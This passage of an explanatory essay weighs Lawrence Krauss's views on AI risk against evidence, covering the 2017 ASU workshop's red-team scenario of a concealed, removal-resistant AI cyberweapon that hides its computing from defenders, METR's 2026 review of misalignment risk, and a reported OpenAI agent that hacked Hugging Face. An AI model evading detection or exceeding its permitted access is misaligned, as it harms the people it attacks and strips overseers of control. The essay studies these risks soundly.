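His argument also seems to apply only to machines that have experiences. Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) contrasts Krauss with the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris, whose worst case is a superintelligence that is not sentient. Such a machine would have no feelings from which to learn empathy. When Krauss spoke to Blaze News in 2025, he did not regard chatbots as sentient, so by his own account the empathy argument offers no reassurance about the systems people use now.

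### "Far less powerful than people imagine"

Krauss's most consistent argument is that AI is weak. In the Big Think video he called it "far less powerful than people imagine" and said he had just heard that robots couldn't even fold laundry. In 2016, Genetic Literacy Project summarised his position as "not soon" rather than "never", with a century or more to go before a machine could match the human brain.

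The laundry example is out of date, since in 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them. Doing laundry is also a poor measure of danger, because a program doesn't need hands to break into a computer or persuade someone to do something.

Krauss has been right so far about the near term. In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment on the Edge website that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without an AI catastrophe. Hawking set no such deadline, so this doesn't count against him.

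Hawking also answered the claim that the danger is remote. Working out how to make advanced AI safe might take decades, he said in the Reddit session, so people should start now and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". If the research needs 30 years, there are 90 years to spare if AGI is 120 years away, but the research is already ten years late if AGI is 20 years away. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made a related point in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had used a survey of experts to argue against Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not addressed the book's main argument, which concerns what a superintelligent machine might do, not when it will arrive.

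Krauss's optimism about the near term is therefore compatible with starting work early, and he did in fact help to start some.

### The 2017 workshop

In February 2017 Krauss organised a workshop at Arizona State University called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, lists his co-organisers as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017) reports that Musk and Tallinn funded the workshop.

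About 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists attended. For homework, they submitted worst-case scenarios, which had to be realistic and set five to 25 years in the future. Those who submitted the winning entries led the panels. In each panel, a red team of about four experts argued for the attack and a blue team of similar size tried to stop it.

One scenario was a cyberweapon that hides, resists removal and spreads beyond its target. The blue team argued that advanced AI would need so much computing power and communication that defenders could spot it. The red team replied that attackers could hide both behind innocent activity, for instance by getting people to play an addictive video game. John Launchbury of the US defence research agency DARPA, who helped lead the session, said the blue team had not done well. Hidden attacks are a problem for Krauss's partnership argument,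 because people can't end a partnership over harm they haven't noticed.

Other sessions dealt more directly with the fears of Hawking and Musk. The programme, ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), includes one on machines that improve themselves and change their objectives. It lists Krauss on the blue team for "AI, Agency, and Disempowerment" with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The red team included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

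According to CSER, the lessons included the need for more work on the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and possible new regulation of automated finance and healthcare. These practical suggestions don't show whether AI could cause human extinction. Krauss told reporters that some of what he had seen informed his thinking about the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. He added that "some things we think of as cataclysmic may turn out to be just fine".

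The workshop doesn't seem to have persuaded Krauss of Tallinn's view. Summarizing an interview that May in *Theoretical Physicist Lawrence Krauss*, Danaylov (2017) noted that Krauss disagreed with Tallinn about the greatest existential risk. Illing (2018) later asked 17 experts for Vox, *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?*, and ASU Fulton Schools reprinted Krauss's answer under the same headline. Krauss found AI "both terrifying and exciting" and thought people should explore the good and bad possibilities in advance, but the dangers he listed were unemployment and hacking, not extinction.

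He has kept to this position on his podcast. In 2023 he released two episodes with the astronomer Martin Rees, another co-founder of CSER, on how science can help with this century's challenges. That December he discussed AI safety with Aaronson, who had spent a year working on it at OpenAI. In his notes Krauss described himself as "less worried than some people" and thought Aaronson was too, but said that careful thinking in advance could save a lot of hand-wringing later. None of the guests that My Podcast Data lists between March 2022 and August 2024 is known mainly for predicting an AI catastrophe. Krauss faced such people at his own workshop, but he has not argued at length with one on the show.

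### What METR found in 2026

The best recent support for Krauss comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which is when models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In October METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

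METR based its conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review therefore supports Krauss's claim that AI is too weak to threaten human survival, at least for these models. It does little to support his other arguments, because METR did not base its conclusion on the developers' control or the models' good values.

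A simple formula shows why the difference matters. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must be able to, it must try, and the safeguards must fail:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first probability is one in 1,000. The risk is then at most one in 1,000, whatever the other two are. If better models raise the first probability to one half, the risk could be as high as one half until someone shows that one of the others is small. The lower limit on the risk therefore holds only while models are weak, and they are improving quickly.

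Krauss could answer that capabilities grow in steps, so evaluators will notice the danger early enough for developers to stop. Like the partnership argument, that answer depends on people noticing the problem before they can end the relationship. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

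## The dangers of AI that Krauss takes seriously

In the Big Think video, Krauss blamed the dangers of AI mostly on people who overestimate their devices and so don't control or monitor them enough. He said the same about cars, weapons and defensive systems. The worry fits his low opinion of current AI, since people can do a lot of damage by relying on a weak machine.

### Over-trust and guessing

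In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

A chatbot that admits when it doesn't know something is harder to over-trust. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which a model can either answer or decline. The firm's *hallucination rate* looks only at the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it guessed wrong instead of declining:

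hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

A model can therefore have a rate of 50% even when fewer than half of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 70 questions out of 100 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 has a rate of 50%, though only 15 of its 85 answers are wrong.

The rates differ widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

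Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot needs to know instead what share of its answers are wrong. The published figures are enough to estimate this share, because a model's overall score on the test is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.

| Model | Questions right | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
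| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | above 65% | 59% | at most about 24% |

The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its score of 48 and its rate of 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra must be above 65%, because only Claude Fable 5.2 got more questions right.

A person who believes every answer GPT-6.2 Astra gives to hard questions could be misled almost one time in four, even though it has more knowledge than nearly every other model. Errors should be rarer on the easier questions that people usually ask. The figures support Krauss's warning about capability, but they don't measure how many users would have believed the wrong answers.

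Models don't have to guess this often. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess can only help, so developers who want high scores have a reason to build models that guess. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Argon's 4% shows that a developer can build a strong model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know.

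Over-trust, which Krauss links to weak machines, can get worse as machines improve. Suppose a program makes mistakes in 20% of its reports and its users carefully check 90% of the reports. Mistakes then slip through in 2% of reports. If a better program makes mistakes in only 5% but its users check just 20%, mistakes slip through in 4%. Something like this happened in 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

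People can also supervise a machine too little because they *underestimate* it. In September 2026 Krauss and Hossenfelder discussed an OpenAI agent that had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. The agent's testers had probably underestimated what it could do. Krauss's advice about control and monitoring still applies, but his explanation of why people neglect them is incomplete.

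### Machines in military command

In his 2015 essay, Krauss urged particular caution about military command. He wrote that people can already destroy much of human life, so it seems worrisome that intelligent machines might one day control the decision to push "the big red button" or launch a smaller attack.

He then argued that the worry may be exaggerated. In his view, people fear machines in this role because they assume machines will lack intuition and personal communication, which human decisions also depend on, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis. Krauss answered that intuition comes from experience and that modern communication isn't limited to telephones and face-to-face conversations. He concluded that, with numerous redundancies and safeguards, machine decisions are "not necessarily worse" than human ones, even in war.

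The answer about intuition is weak for nuclear war. A chess program can gain experience by playing millions of games, but there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Developers could train a machine on simulated crises, but it would learn their assumptions about how leaders behave.

Human officers haven't fought such a war either, but they can draw on wider experience. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and he didn't fully trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

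Krauss is right that people don't set a high standard. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to consent. The story also supports Krauss's faith in redundancy, although the safeguard in this case was a second person.

Redundancy works only if the checks are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine wrongly recommends a launch in one crisis out of 1,000, and that an officer who judges the evidence separately also goes wrong one time in 1,000. Both will be wrong in one crisis out of a million. If the officer accepts the machine's recommendation without checking it a tenth of the time, both will be wrong in about one crisis out of 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

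Krauss's caution and his reassurance are therefore compatible only if people keep checking the machine. In the Big Think video he warned that they may not, citing weapons as an example. The video is the better guide to the danger because in the essay he assumed safeguards without asking whether people would maintain them under pressure.

His reassurance is surprising from someone who spent years warning about nuclear weapons. He helped lead the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for 12 years, and in 2017 he and the retired admiral David Titley explained in the New York Times why its Doomsday Clock had moved closer to midnight.

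The Bulletin is now more worried about AI in nuclear command than Krauss was in 2015. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command expects a human always to make the final decision on nuclear weapons, but finds it conceivable that AI will be part of the systems that support the decision. The Bulletin's experts warn that depending too heavily on "black-box systems" could be a serious danger even if a human makes the final decision. This is Krauss's over-trust argument applied to the case where a mistake would do the most harm. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) calls for the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command. Krauss had left the Bulletin's board by then, so the statement isn't evidence of his view.

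### Jobs and concentrated wealth

By 2025 Krauss was talking more about AI's effects on jobs and wealth. He told Blaze News that AI will put many people out of work and that the resulting wealth will "go into one place". He expected "mega-wealthy individuals and companies" to develop AI systems that bring them huge resources, and a few companies to dominate their sectors with AI "light-years ahead" of their competitors'. But he said that AI would ideally do menial tasks and free people for better things, and that if the gains were spread widely "it'd be fine."

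Call centers are a good place to test the claim about jobs, because chatbots can do some of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by a workforce data firm, found that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarter-end counts since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. Because the count is global, companies moving work to another country can't explain the fall.

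The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing doesn't prove that AI caused it, because companies have also been moving customers to websites and apps. A fall of about 2% a year is far from the "huge dislocations of society" that Krauss fears. But in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

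The Philippines, one of the world's main centers for outsourced office work, is a counterexample so far. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. The industry's own association says employment rose by about 60,000 that year, or roughly 3%. These figures cover more than call centers and stop at the end of 2025, so they don't contradict Revelio's. The Philippines can also gain jobs while the world loses them overall.

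AI may even be helping it to do so. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The magazine also cites earlier research that found automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. AI could similarly help a worker in Manila serve customers who once needed someone closer to home. Total employment depends on how much extra work the lower cost attracts. If AI halves the labor needed for each call, companies will need fewer workers unless the number of calls at least doubles.

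Headcounts can also miss the people who suffer first. The Straits Times identifies entry-level openings as the problem in the Philippines. An industry can keep its experienced staff, and even grow, while becoming harder for young people to enter. Krauss's sense of displacement doesn't cover these young people, because they never had the jobs.

The employment figures show little about who gets the money. When AI replaces a worker, the saved wages may go to the employer, to the company that supplies the AI, or to customers through lower prices. Competition among AI suppliers has passed some of the gains on to their customers. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October 2026 but had fallen behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI by 17 November. No supplier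 was far ahead of the others, though the lead moved among a few very rich companies.

Cheap AI could still concentrate wealth if the businesses that buy it keep the savings as profit. Krauss gave no figures to show that they do, so his claim about wealth remains a reasonable suspicion. He also didn't say how to share the gains. A government could tax AI profits and pay the money out to its citizens, but an American tax wouldn't help a Filipino who can't find a first office job unless the United States sent some of the money abroad.

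### Critical thinking as a remedy

Krauss's main remedy is education. He told Blaze News that schools should teach people to "search critically and question what they see" and to look at many different sources. He thinks knowing facts matters less than being able to think critically and "tell the wheat from the chaff".

This is good advice for chatbot users, and it would have saved the New York lawyers from their fine. But Krauss underrates the value of knowing facts. A reader who knows roughly how much energy a gram of matter contains will notice when a chatbot gets it wrong, but someone new to the subject has no reason to be suspicious. Checking everything also takes time, often as much as the chatbot saved. Developers can reduce over-trust in a way that schools can't, by building models that flag uncertain answers so that people can decide what to check.

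Education helps much less with his other worries. An officer with a few minutes to judge a missile warning can't consult many sources, and critical thinking won't replace lost wages.

In the Big Think video, Krauss also worried that machines may improve faster than society can adapt. His example was a New York restaurant where half the customers were staring at their phones instead of talking to each other. He discussed the social effects of AI again in a podcast on 28 November 2024 with Nicholas Christakis, a Yale sociologist and physician who argues that evolution has equipped people to form good societies. Krauss wrote in his notes on the episode, *Nicholas Christakis*, that they ended by discussing how AI will affect human societies, but he didn't say what either of them concluded. Christakis and Hirokazu Shirado had tested part of this question in an experiment. They reported in 2017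 that groups of people solved a coordination puzzle faster when they played alongside a few simple bots, which sometimes moved at random.

Krauss does not endorse a specific law or policy on AI in any of his known essays, interviews or podcast notes. In September 2026, he and Hossenfelder discussed a blog post by Anthropic's chief executive that Krauss described as arguing for a pause in AI development. In his notes on the discussion, which the Origins Project Foundation (2026) published on 23 September, he promised to separate "real concerns and imaginary concerns" and wrote that things are "neither as bad, nor as good as they might seem", but he did not say whether he supported a pause.
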